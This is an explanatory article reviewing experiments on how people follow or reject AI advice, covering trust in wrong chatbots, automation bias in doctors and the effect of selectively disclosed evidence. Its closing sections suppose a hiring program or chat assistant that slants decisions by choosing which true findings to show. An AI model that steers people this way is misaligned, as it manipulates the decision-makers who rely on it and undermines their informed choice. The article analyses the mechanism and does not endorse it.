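People who could use AI gave more answers but fewer correct ones, so the advice must have replaced some correct answers that they would have given on their own. In the one experiment that measured confidence, people without money at stake rated their confidence at 30 out of 100 when they worked alone and 76 when they could use AI.

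Having money at stake helped somewhat. AI users with money at stake gave more correct answers than other AI users in all three experiments and declined more questions in the last two. When advice was optional, they also asked for it less often. The researchers had predicted that stakes would increase declining less among people with AI than among those without it, but the increase did not differ significantly between the two groups.

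Under the payment rule, an answer was worth giving only if it was more likely right than wrong. In the experiment with reminders, people with AI and money at stake answered 16% of the questions correctly and about 76% incorrectly, which works out to a loss of about 36 cents over the six questions. People without AI lost about 3 cents, mainly because they declined to answer far more often.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the drop in "I don't know" answers cannot be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. That follows for someone who knows how the questions were chosen, but the participants didn't know, and the experimenters never told them which model they were using. A person whose chatbot is usually right about everyday facts could reasonably be 76% sure of its answer about a turtle, and would then have no reason to say "I don't know". Her mistake,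 if it is one, is to assume that the tool is as reliable on obscure questions as on common ones. The effect of money suggests that some participants had doubts but acted on them only when errors cost them money. The researchers list advice that is usually correct as an untested case.

### Assistants that are always wrong

If misplaced trust comes from experience with better advice, people might correct it after a few bad conversations. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and facts. They then discussed five of these questions with an adviser and could change their answers. In the main comparison, the adviser was a language model that argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations.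 The fifth conversation showed how much that record had affected people's willingness to follow the model's advice.

When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, consistently helpful assistants persuaded them 67% of the time and consistently unhelpful ones 21%. When participants did not learn the answer, helpful assistants persuaded them 38% of the time and unhelpful ones 48%, rates the researchers treat as equal. Reliance started high and fell only when people saw evidence of errors, so people who had no way to spot the errors did not become more cautious after four bad conversations.

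Participants had little knowledge of their own to check the assistant against. In a trial run, students got 47% of the questions right, slightly worse than guessing, while rating their confidence at 64%. Jones and colleagues also found that advisers arguing for the truth had an advantage only when participants were already very confident in their own answers. People who know more about the subject should be better at catching a bad assistant without outside feedback.

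### Algorithm aversion and the West Point cadets

People also reject good automated advice. Algorithm aversion means preferring one's own or another person's judgment to an algorithm's despite evidence that the algorithm is more reliable. Algorithm appreciation means preferring advice from an algorithm to the same advice from a person. Jones and colleagues cite Dietvorst et al. (2015) for aversion and Logg et al. (2019) for appreciation. They conclude that people trust computers too little in some circumstances and too much in others.

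*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) illustrates the danger of algorithm aversion with the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew followed their own wrong judgment instead.

Their experiment compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 university-educated members of the public, aged 25 or under, from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to classify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

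Both groups mostly kept their first answer. The public changed it in 23% of the rounds with advice and the cadets in 14%. A breakdown by type of advice in the same paper gives rates about half as high, with a similar gap between the groups. Random advice on a two-way choice contradicts a person's first answer about half the time, so even using the higher rates, the public switched to the advised answer in at most about 46% of disagreements and the cadets in at most about 28%.

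In the easier rounds, where participants could check all three features against a guide, the public switched to a wrong AI recommendation in 9% of trials. Kahn and colleagues concluded that the cadets were less prone to such errors and that their trust was better calibrated, possibly because of their training. In support of this, cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the adviser had undergone extensive testing as when told it was still in training, while the public hardly responded to that information.

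But the cadets were also much better at recognising aircraft. In the practice rounds they were right 77% of the time and the public 52%, barely better than guessing. Someone who is usually right should change her answer less often, whatever she thinks of AI. The public also took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and either group's answers might have changed in between.

In Kahn and colleagues' study, the public changed their answers in 12.1% of rounds with AI advice and 11.1% of rounds with advice from a human analyst. The cadets changed theirs in 6.5% and 6.1%. Both groups resisted the two advisers about equally, so they were probably just attached to their own first answers, like the people who move only a third of the way toward a colleague's estimate. Kahn and colleagues count every rejection of correct AI advice as algorithm aversion, but that label fits these results poorly.

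### Why studies find both too much reliance and too little

Some of the disagreement comes from differences between the tasks. A participant who has no idea what colour the turtle is has no opinion to give up when she takes the chatbot's answer, while a cadet who has just compared a wing with a diagram has a reason to stand by what he saw. Valerio Capraro, interviewed in IBM's *Why wrong AI advice makes people more certain*, contrasted people's partial use of human advice with the film experiments, which he said looked "more like outsourcing the judgment altogether". But in most of the research on partial use, participants estimate numbers, so they can move part of the way towards the advice, which they can't do when the choice is between green and red. The film experiments also had no human adviser for comparison.

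Jones and colleagues compared AI and human advisers on the same kind of question, and participants relied on the AI 83% of the time and on the humans 65% of the time. The advisers held real conversations with participants, so the language models may have argued better than the human advisers did. The aircraft experiment gave identical recommendations under different labels, and the label made almost no difference. These results suggest that people follow chatbots largely because of what the chatbots write, and less because they prefer machines.

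Results also depend on feedback. People soon become wary of an assistant if they find out after each decision that it was wrong, but they keep trusting it if they never find out. Most workplaces give partial feedback at best. A hiring panel that uses a recommendation program eventually learns how the people it appointed turned out, so it can discover that the program recommended someone unsuitable. But it never learns how the rejected applicants would have done, so the program can wrongly advise rejecting people for years without losing the panel's trust.

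The same decision can count as over-reliance by one measure and under-reliance by another. Suppose a worker is 60% sure of her answer to a two-option question, and an AI that is right 88% of the time on such questions disagrees with her. If the two have separate evidence, she should switch and be about 83% sure of the AI's answer. If she gives the AI's evidence only 0.285 of its proper weight, the figure Kong and colleagues estimated, she still switches, but is only 54% sure. A researcher who measures weight will find under-reliance, while one who counts accepted errors will record over-reliance if the AI is wrong.

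Percentages also depend on which cases a researcher divides by. The 9% for the public in the aircraft experiment is a share of 1,592 trials, which is about the number of easier rounds in which 702 people would have received any AI advice. In many of those rounds, the advice was correct or matched a wrong first answer, so nobody could have switched from a right answer to a wrong one. If the public's first answers were right about 52% of the time, as they were during practice, wrong advice would have contradicted a right answer in only about 26% of the trials. The public would then have given up a correct answer in about a third of those trials.

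## What makes people more or less likely to follow wrong advice

On a hiring panel, a member who has recruited for twenty years, one who started last month and one who is in a hurry may respond quite differently to the same bad recommendation from a program. If the panel must write a page of reasons whenever it overrules the program, all of them may accept recommendations they would otherwise have questioned. Researchers have studied each of these circumstances, mostly with doctors. Their results are easy to misread, because something that makes people reject more wrong advice may also make them reject more correct advice.

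### Expertise

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. Beside each image they saw a rating that they believed came from a new AI product but that the researchers had simulated. To make the system seem credible, the researchers made the first ten ratings correct. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

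| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well with correct suggestions, so experience mattered mainly when the suggestion was wrong. In those cases, even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong. It is unclear from these figures how many of those mistakes they would have made without a suggestion.

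Experts also resist good advice. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, doctors diagnosed ear images and then saw an AI's diagnosis. When the two differed, professors switched to the AI's diagnosis 66% of the time, compared with 84% for senior residents and 80% for junior residents. The AI's diagnosis was correct in 96% of the cases where doctors switched to it. The professors refused to switch 26 times and were correct in only 11 of those cases, so their greater resistance did not make them good at spotting when the AI was wrong.

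*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* reports a simulation in which physicians changed their prescriptions in 46% of trials after seeing an AI's recommendation. Physicians whose own judgment was unusual, with a first dose far from their colleagues' average, were not significantly more likely to accept an unsafe recommendation.

### Physicians who kept believing a false label

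*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether experts correct an AI once they see the results of following it, with 223 physicians in two experiments. Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients who had an invented disease, one at a time. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

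The patients' labels were unrelated to their recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. At the end, physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | Drug equally effective for all (105 physicians) | Drug useless for all (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
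| "Highly sensitive" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "less sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

Physicians who followed the label produced evidence that seemed to confirm it. In the first experiment, they gave the drug to more of the patients labeled "highly sensitive", so about 19 of those 30 recovered, compared with about 14 of the other 30. A physician had to ignore those totals and compare the recovery rates of only the treated patients in each group to discover that the label was wrong.

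Sixty patients also provide only weak evidence against the label. In the first experiment, a typical physician treated about 27 patients in one group and 17 in the other. If the true recovery rates were equal, the observed difference between the groups would have a standard error of about 14 percentage points. A physician who initially believed the AI could therefore reasonably still have suspected some difference at the end. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to the label may have been appropriate when the disease and the drug were both unfamiliar.

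This defence does not apply to the useless drug. A typical physician in the second experiment saw about 35 treated and 25 untreated patients, and both groups recovered at the same rate. These results make an effect of 47 points, let alone 68, very unlikely. Because 68 is close to the percentage of treated patients who recovered, some physicians may have misread the question. But that wouldn't explain why they rated the drug 20 points lower for patients with the other label.

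### Training

Physicians can know a lot about medicine without knowing how language models fail. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what these models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*).

Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using conventional resources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive unaltered recommendations. For the other 22, they planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), physicians earned points for plausible diagnoses, for findings that supported or opposed each diagnosis, for their top diagnosis and for sensible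 next steps. Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group each answer came from.

About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, as NEJM Clinician reported.

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

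The 95% confidence intervals in the preprint run from 8.3 to 19.7 points for the score and from 10.0 to 26.6 for the top diagnosis. The averages seem to cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the unadjusted gaps on the cases with errors were about 23 and 29 points. The physicians who never opened ChatGPT's advice could not have been misled by it, so the gaps were probably larger for those who did.

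Twenty hours of training did not make the physicians in the trial immune to wrong advice. The trial can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had received it. Skitka compared trained with untrained students and found that training did not reduce omission errors. Qazi's team has since tried prompting physicians at the moment of decision, in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026).

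### Whether the error came from automation

In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected that it shows the effect of inaccurate information from any source. A physician who reads a wrong diagnosis in a colleague's referral letter may err just as often. Both groups in the trial received advice from ChatGPT, so the results can't show whether the source of the advice matters.

A control group that received the same flawed text under an experienced physician's name would largely show whether attributing the advice to ChatGPT matters. A fourth group should receive the unaltered text under the physician's name, because physicians may pay more or less attention to a colleague. The researchers could then compare how much the errors lowered scores under each name. If the errors lowered scores by 14 points under both names, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu would be right. If they lowered scores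 by 14 points under ChatGPT's name but only 8 under the colleague's, the other 6 would be an effect of believing that the advice came from a machine.

Such a trial would have to be much larger. Qazi's team planned for 25 physicians per group and expected to detect a difference of 8 points. On the same assumptions, a trial with four groups of 25 could detect a difference between the two falls only if it were at least about 11 points.

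Unaltered advice probably helped the physicians who used it, so part of the 14-point gap may be help that the other group did not get. Measuring that part would require a group with no advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* shows why this comparison matters. Physicians who saw a wrong AI suggestion made the same wrong diagnosis 57% of the time. When the researchers hid the wrong suggestion, physicians still made the AI's mistake 40% of the time. The difference was not statistically significant, and without the hidden suggestions for comparison, all 57% might have looked like over-reliance.

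The objection matters more for the theory than for a hospital. If physicians copied ChatGPT's diagnosis instead of working through the case, they showed automation bias in the usual sense, even if they would have copied a colleague too. The patient is harmed equally either way. But if the source makes no difference, warnings specifically about machines will not address the problem, and habits that protect against a colleague's mistakes should also protect against ChatGPT's.

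### Workload and time pressure

People under time pressure have less time to check advice or to work out an answer without it. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task after a two-week break with predictions from a working AI system. The predictions were highly accurate for about half of the images. In each round, the experts had a ten-second countdown for half of the images.

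The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that direct DNA sequencing requires. In 67 of the 560 aided estimates, an expert switched to the same side of that threshold as the AI. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38, or about 7% of all aided estimates, replaced a correct judgment with a wrong one. On average, though, the AI brought estimates closer to the truth.

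In a study by Rosbach and colleagues, experts abandoned a correct judgment equally often with and without time pressure, in 19 of 280 estimates in each condition. Their resulting estimates missed the true percentage by an average of 27.8 points under time pressure and 19.4 points without it. Rosbach and colleagues concluded that time pressure makes automation bias more severe, but this difference is weak evidence. With only 19 widely varying errors in each condition, the 8.4-point difference has a standard error of about 6 points.

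There was better evidence that experts relied more on the AI when a countdown hurried them. Their average on a measure similar to weight of advice rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant increase. Relying more on the AI may also have been sensible, because the best weight to give an adviser goes up as a person's own estimates get worse. Working alone, the experts missed the true percentage by an average of 13.6 points without the countdown and 15.3 with it.

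The 7% may be too high, because experts who judge the same image twice, two weeks apart, sometimes change their minds without help from an AI, and no group repeated the task unaided. In the study of ear images, doctors replaced 46 correct diagnoses with wrong ones after seeing the AI's answer, but in 33 of those cases the AI had agreed with their correct diagnosis, so they cannot have been following it.

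Rosbach and colleagues cite two earlier experiments on time pressure with conflicting results. When time was short, people depended more on automation in one and less in the other. A countdown also poorly imitates a heavy workload, which in a pathology department comes from the number of cases. The flight simulations described earlier imitate such a workload better, and in them people neglected the automated task only when they had other tasks to do. Yet Rosbach and colleagues also note that automation bias occurs in people with a single task, perhaps because some advice is hard to verify however much time they have.

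### The effort of correcting an error

Many systems let people accept a suggestion with one click but require more work to reject it. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of this extra work on 2,784 online workers. The workers checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions, with the original table on the same screen. Half of them only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the other half also had to type in the correct one.

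Workers who had to type the correction rejected fewer wrong figures and fewer correct ones than workers who only had to mark errors. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but this difference disappeared in a statistical model that took other factors into account. The extra effort seems to have made people more reluctant to object without making them worse at judging the figures.

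Whether that reluctance does harm depends on how often the system is wrong and how serious a missed error is. Four of the seven figures that counted toward accuracy were wrong, a far higher error rate than a useful tool would have. If a hiring program made one mistake in 50, a panel that had to justify every objection might make fewer mistakes in total, because it would overrule fewer correct recommendations. But it would also miss more of the program's errors, and one of those might matter more than several unnecessary objections. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group flag errors and another correct them, so that flagging an error takes no more effort than accepting it.

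Offering some workers a £0.75 bonus if they were among the most accurate 10% made no clear difference, perhaps because the bonus was too small or too unlikely to motivate them. Beck and colleagues also made the AI's first three figures either all correct or all wrong. This had no significant effect on how workers treated the next seven, perhaps because three examples are too few to create or destroy trust.

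Knowledge made a much larger difference than the effort of typing a correction, which can only deter people who have already noticed an error. Workers caught 82% of figures with a wrong digit and about 77% of those copied from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that broke the definitions in the instructions.

### Attitudes to AI

A week before the task, Beck and colleagues surveyed 1,230 of the workers about AI and automation. Those with more favourable views accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate. Sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. The researchers call these attitudes the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of age, sex and ethnicity.

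The task favoured sceptics because four of the seven figures were wrong. Rejecting all seven without looking would have scored 57%, and accepting them all would have scored 43%. With a system that is right nine times in ten, those scores would be 10% and 90%. The results therefore show that sceptics reject more suggestions, but not that they are generally better at telling which ones are wrong. An employer who chose reviewers for their distrust of AI might lose accuracy with a good system.

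Vinas and colleagues found that neither general attitudes to AI nor ratings of this AI's reliability significantly predicted how closely the treatment decisions of the 105 physicians in their first experiment followed its labels. This is weaker evidence against the emissions study than it seems, because a sample of 105 can easily miss a moderate effect, and the result for positive attitudes was close to the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.073). The physicians also answered the questions about attitudes and reliability after the task, which could have influenced their answers.

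### Advice that fits what people already believe

Selective adherence means following advice mainly when it fits a stereotype or a belief one already holds. It can lead to unequal results even when a program makes the same number of mistakes about each group. For example, suppose a program wrongly rejects ten of 100 qualified applicants from each of two universities, and a panel reviews its decisions. The panel thinks highly of the first university, so it questions those ten rejections and reverses eight. It finds the rejections from the second university plausible and reverses only two. The panel has then wrongly rejected two applicants from the first university and eight from the second.

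In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for selective adherence in the Netherlands. They found it among ordinary citizens but not in a later experiment on civil servants. *Artificial intelligence in otolaryngology*, a review of AI in ear, nose and throat medicine, cites their work for the claim that selective adherence may influence decisions in "complex healthcare environments". Doctors may well behave this way, but experiments on citizens and civil servants are at best indirect evidence about them.

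People can be right to trust advice more when it agrees with their own view, because that view may rest on good separate evidence, such as an interview. A stereotype about an applicant's university, by contrast, adds little to what a panel member knows about him once she has interviewed him and seen his test scores.

An experimenter can separate the two by giving panels identical files and advice and changing only the applicant's group. If panels follow a negative recommendation more often for one group, the difference must come from their beliefs about that group. An employer can make a rougher check by comparing how often its panels overrule the program for each group. The employer would miss the problem if it checked only the program, because the program's error rate in the example is 10% for both universities.

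## Leaving evidence out: why one-sided selections persuade

Suppose a hiring panel has two finalists, A and B, and ten findings bear on the choice, such as references, work samples and test results. Each finding favours A with probability 0.6 if A is the better candidate and 0.4 if B is, independently of the others. Five findings favour A and five favour B. A program writes a four-line summary using four of the findings that favour A. Every line is true and the program recommends nobody, but a panel member who relies on the summary can become fairly sure that A is better.

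### Ten findings, four of them shown

How sure she should be depends on how the program chose the four findings. Assume that she starts with even odds. If she takes the four as a random sample, each one multiplies the odds on A by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5:

1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 5.06, and 5.06 / (5.06 + 1) = 84%.

Now suppose she knows that the program shows four findings for A whenever at least four exist. All she can learn from the summary is that at least four of the ten favour A. Adding up the binomial probabilities of four, five and so on up to ten gives a 94.5% chance of this if A is better and a 61.8% chance if B is better:

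0.945 / 0.618 = 1.53, and 1.53 / (1.53 + 1) = 60%.

A colleague who reads all ten findings multiplies the odds by 1.5 five times and divides them by 1.5 five times, so he stays at 50%.

Most of the rise from 50% to 84% therefore comes from the first reader's mistake about how the program chose. The second reader makes no mistake, because across many pairs of finalists, A is better in 60% of the cases where the program can fill its four lines. She can't tell that this case is one of the less favourable to A, because the summary would look the same if nine findings favoured A.

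### One side of a legal dispute

People often reason like the first reader even when they know that they have seen only one side. Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, gave 137 students short accounts of six legal cases. Some students read both sides' arguments in every case. The rest read neutral background information, either alone or with the arguments of one side. All of them estimated how many of 20 "jurors", who had read both sides, had voted for the plaintiff. (In criminal cases this meant the prosecution, and in custody cases the mother.)

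The researchers repeatedly reminded the one-sided readers that the jurors had seen more than they had. They also made the missing arguments easy to guess, because neither side added facts to the background. In one case, a union representative sued a drugstore that had him arrested for insisting on talking to employees on the shop floor. He argued that the store had allowed these conversations for three years. A student who read only his side could have guessed that the store would cite the union contract, since the background said the contract supported the store.

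A later experiment with 203 students used videos of actors who played the lawyers in two of the cases.

| Arguments seen | Estimated votes for the plaintiff, written cases | Estimated votes for the plaintiff, videos |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's only | 12.3 | 12.6 |
| Both sides' | 11.3 | 9.9 |
| Defendant's only | 9.5 | 7.7 |

The gap between the two kinds of one-sided reader was 2.8 votes out of 20 in the first experiment and 4.9 in the second. In the first experiment, it ranged from half a vote to almost six across cases, and it tended to be larger when both sides had strong and equally persuasive arguments. Six cases are too few to establish that pattern firmly, but if it holds, one-sided selection has the most influence on close decisions.

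Students also gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the true number of votes. Those who had read one side gave slightly narrower ranges than those who had read both, 10.4 votes against 11.1 in the first experiment and 7.9 against 8.6 in the second. Their ranges should have been wider, because they had to guess the missing arguments as well as the votes. Their estimates were no more accurate, and in some comparisons were less accurate. Brenner and colleagues suggest that confidence depends mainly on how coherent the available information is. One side's case is more coherent than a dispute, so leaving out the other side can make a reader both more biased and more confident.

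In a final experiment, 149 students each read one side of two cases. Half of them first rated how strong the other side's arguments were likely to be compared with the ones they had read. Answering this question cut the gap from 7.1 votes to 2.7. On average, these students expected the missing side to be only slightly weaker, so the other students had probably failed to think about it rather than underestimated it. Most of the students who answered the question also said, correctly, that seeing both sides should make them more confident.

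The smaller gap shows that the students' estimates depended less on which side they saw, but not that the estimates became more accurate, because nobody in that experiment read both sides. The question may also work less well when a selection leaves out facts, because missing facts are harder to guess than a lawyer's reply to a known contract.

### Numbers that never reached the screen

It is hard to say exactly how much a reader of legal arguments should allow for what is missing. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, used numbers so that he could calculate the right answer. A computer drew six numbers, each equally likely to be 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 or 150, and participants earned more the closer they came to guessing the average of the six. Each participant saw one number and first guessed whether the average was above or below 100. An automated source then showed them more of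 the numbers. If they had guessed "above", it showed every remaining number above 100, and added lower ones only to bring the total shown to three. If they had guessed "below", it did the reverse.

Enke explained this rule, and participants had to answer questions about it correctly before they could start, so they had what they needed to correct for the selection. Someone who had guessed "above" knew that every missing number was 50, 70 or 90, with an average of 70. A control group saw the same numbers, plus a 70 or a 130 in place of each missing one.

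In one task, the first number was 150, and the source then showed 110, 150 and 110 but withheld 50 and 90. The four visible numbers average 130. Counting each missing number as 70 gives (520 + 140) / 6 = 110. The 38 people in the control group gave an average answer of 109.8. The 74 people who had to allow for the missing numbers themselves gave an average answer of 119.4, about halfway between 110 and the 130 they would have given if they had ignored the missing numbers.

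Few participants corrected halfway for the missing evidence. Of the 224 participants across the main version and two variations, about a third were roughly right. Another 51 (23%) consistently came closest to averaging what was on the screen as if nothing were missing. Most of the others corrected by different amounts in different tasks. Among participants whose answers followed a stable pattern, 87% corrected either fully or not at all.

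Most of those who failed to correct for the missing numbers could probably have done the arithmetic. When Enke asked participants what ten numbers would average if all were above 100, or all below it, almost 80% got it right. He also ran a version in which the source chose at random which numbers to show, so the visible ones were not slanted. Many participants still averaged only the visible numbers, although they knew that each missing one was worth 100 on average. They seem to have ignored whatever was off the screen, whether it had been left out selectively or at random.

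Three changes reduced this neglect, which Enke measured on a scale from 0 (full correction) to 1 (none).

- A hint on the screen to pay attention to the numbers not shown lowered average neglect from 0.50 to 0.30.
- Replacing awkward numbers such as 104 and 136 with a plain 130 lowered it by about a quarter of a point. The missing numbers were all 70 in both versions, so correcting for them was equally easy.
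- Basing the average on two numbers instead of six lowered it by a similar amount.

The last two results suggest that people who are busy combining the evidence in front of them have less attention left for what is missing. A panel comparing sixty dense summaries is busy in the same way. Feedback did not help participants who had completed six tasks and seen the true average after each round; they neglected the missing numbers as much as anyone else. In an earlier set of similar experiments, participants saw the answers of two others who had received the same selected numbers, and mostly kept their own. Discussion is unlikely to help much when all the panel members have read the same summary, although members who hold different facts could correct one another.

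Selected evidence can mislead people even when no adviser chose it. Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024), in *Everyday Econometricians*, found strong evidence of selection neglect in an investment game where people learned from the outcomes of others. The bias was worse when the other investors were more sophisticated. This makes sense if sophisticated investors carry out only promising projects, because their visible results then make projects in general look better than they are.

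### Why silence should count as bad news

In theory, an adviser gains nothing by leaving out bad news. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of an argument for this in 1981. Suppose every applicant has a test score from 1 to 5, with each score equally likely. An agency that wants its applicant hired can show the hiring panel a certificate of his score or say nothing about the test, but it cannot forge a certificate.

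If the panel treated silence as an average score of 3, the agency would show every 4 and 5, because those certificates would improve the panel's opinion. Silence would then mean a 1, 2 or 3, which average 2, so the agency would do better to show the 3s too. That leaves the 1s and 2s, which average 1.5, so the agency should also show the 2s. In the end the agency has reason to hide only the 1s, so the panel can read silence as a 1 and learn every score, even though the agency is free to conceal any of them.

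The same reasoning applies to the ten findings if the program could have shown as many as it liked. A panel member who knows there are ten would assume that the six missing findings favour B. B would then be ahead by two findings, so the odds on A would be 1/1.5², or 0.44, and she would put A's chance at 31%. A program meant to promote A would do better to show her the fifth favourable finding as well, which would raise her estimate to 50%, the same as if she had read all ten.

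The argument assumes that the panel knows the information exists and which way the agency wants to influence the decision. It also assumes that the agency can prove what it says at no cost and has enough space to say it, and that each side works through the chain of reasoning and expects the other to do the same. With a four-line limit, the argument fails for the ten findings, because even a program with nine findings for A would have to leave out five of them.

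Doubt about whether the information exists also gives bad news somewhere to hide. Suppose half of all applicants never took the test. They would have scored 3 on average, and the panel can't tell them from applicants whose agency is hiding a score. If the agency hides only the 1s and 2s, applicants without a certificate have an average score of

(0.5 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 2) / 0.7 = 2.6.

An agency whose applicant scored 2 now gains by staying silent, while one whose applicant scored 3 still gains by showing the certificate, so the chain stops there. The panel is as suspicious as it should be, but it still overrates every applicant whose low score the agency has hidden.

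Human readers are often less suspicious than the theory predicts. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested it in a simple game where a sender had private information and a receiver had to act on whatever the sender disclosed. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders withheld.

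How much senders withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and on average their expectations were accurate. Their behavior was therefore consistent with the theory's logic, because full disclosure benefits senders only if receivers treat silence as bad news, and these receivers were too trusting. A VoxEU column on voluntary disclosure concluded that policymakers should help customers "to understand the sound of silence".

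Jin and colleagues found that receivers were too trusting when they did not get repeated feedback, whereas feedback made no difference in Enke's experiment. Learning to allow for missing information may have been easier in Jin and colleagues' game, where receivers only had to discover that silence usually means bad news. Enke's participants saw how far off they were, but had to work out for themselves that the missing numbers were the reason.

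### A prosecutor who hides nothing

An adviser can also influence a fully rational person without concealing any result. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor and a judge. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge considers convicting an innocent defendant and acquitting a guilty one equally bad, so she convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor always wants a conviction.

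The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which forensic tests to order, whom to subpoena and what to ask an expert witness. The law requires him to report the full outcome. With no investigation, the judge would acquit everyone, since a 30% chance of guilt is below her threshold for conviction. If the investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in every seven innocent ones. For 100 defendants, the results are as follows:

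| Result of the investigation | Guilty | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points to guilt, and the judge convicts | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Points to innocence, and the judge acquits | 0 | 40 | 40 |

When the result points to guilt, the chance that the defendant is guilty is 30 in 60, just enough for the judge to convict. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants, even though she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get as many convictions as possible. She is indifferent at exactly 50% and is assumed to convict. This assumption matters little, because if the investigation cleared one more innocent defendant, she would prefer to convict the remaining 59.

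The prosecutor cannot raise the judge's average belief in guilt. She is 50% sure of guilt in 60 cases and 0% sure in 40, which averages to the 30% she started with. But he can choose how her beliefs are spread around that average. He loses no convictions by making her certain of innocence in 40 cases, because she would have acquitted those defendants anyway, and doing so lets him raise her belief in the other 60 just enough for her to convict. According to Kamenica and Gentzkow, a sender can gain in this way whenever the receiver would not already do what he wants and small changes in her belief would not alter her choice.

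The judge gains nothing from this evidence. If she acquitted everyone, she would be wrong about the 30 guilty defendants, and with the investigation she is wrong about 30 innocent ones instead. A hiring program could have a similar effect if its designers reported every result in full but chose an easy test that every suitable applicant and many unsuitable ones pass.

The 60% is the best the prosecutor can do, and it requires knowing exactly what the judge believes. If only 25% of defendants were guilty, the same investigation would point to guilt for 25 guilty and about 32 innocent defendants out of every 100. Their chance of guilt would be 44%, below the 50% the judge needs to convict, so she would acquit everyone. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) considers a prosecutor who knows only that the court convicts 40% of defendants. With a 50% threshold, that rate is consistent with any share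 of guilty defendants from 20% to 70%, so the prosecutor has to look for an investigation that works reasonably well across the whole range.

### Why good reasoning is not enough

Hiding evidence and choosing which tests to run call for different defences. When an agency hides a test score, the score still exists, so the panel can ask for it, require its disclosure or penalise the agency for withholding it. These measures don't help the judge, because the prosecutor has already disclosed everything he found. A more informative test might have cleared the 30 innocent defendants she convicts, but nobody ran it, so she has no result to request.

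The program with the four-line summary combines the two approaches. It hides existing findings, but its designers fixed the rule before anyone knew what a particular file contained, much as the prosecutor fixes his investigation in advance. A chat assistant that selects arguments can do the same, even if nobody wrote its rule down. Suppose the panel member knows the program's rule, sees no findings when fewer than four favour A, and chooses whichever finalist is more likely to be better. She will choose A in 78% of cases, although A is better in only half of them.

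It is still rational for her to use the summary, even though its slant leads her to choose A too often. With it she chooses the wrong finalist about 34% of the time, compared with 50% if she ignored it and tossed a coin, and 27% if she read all ten findings.

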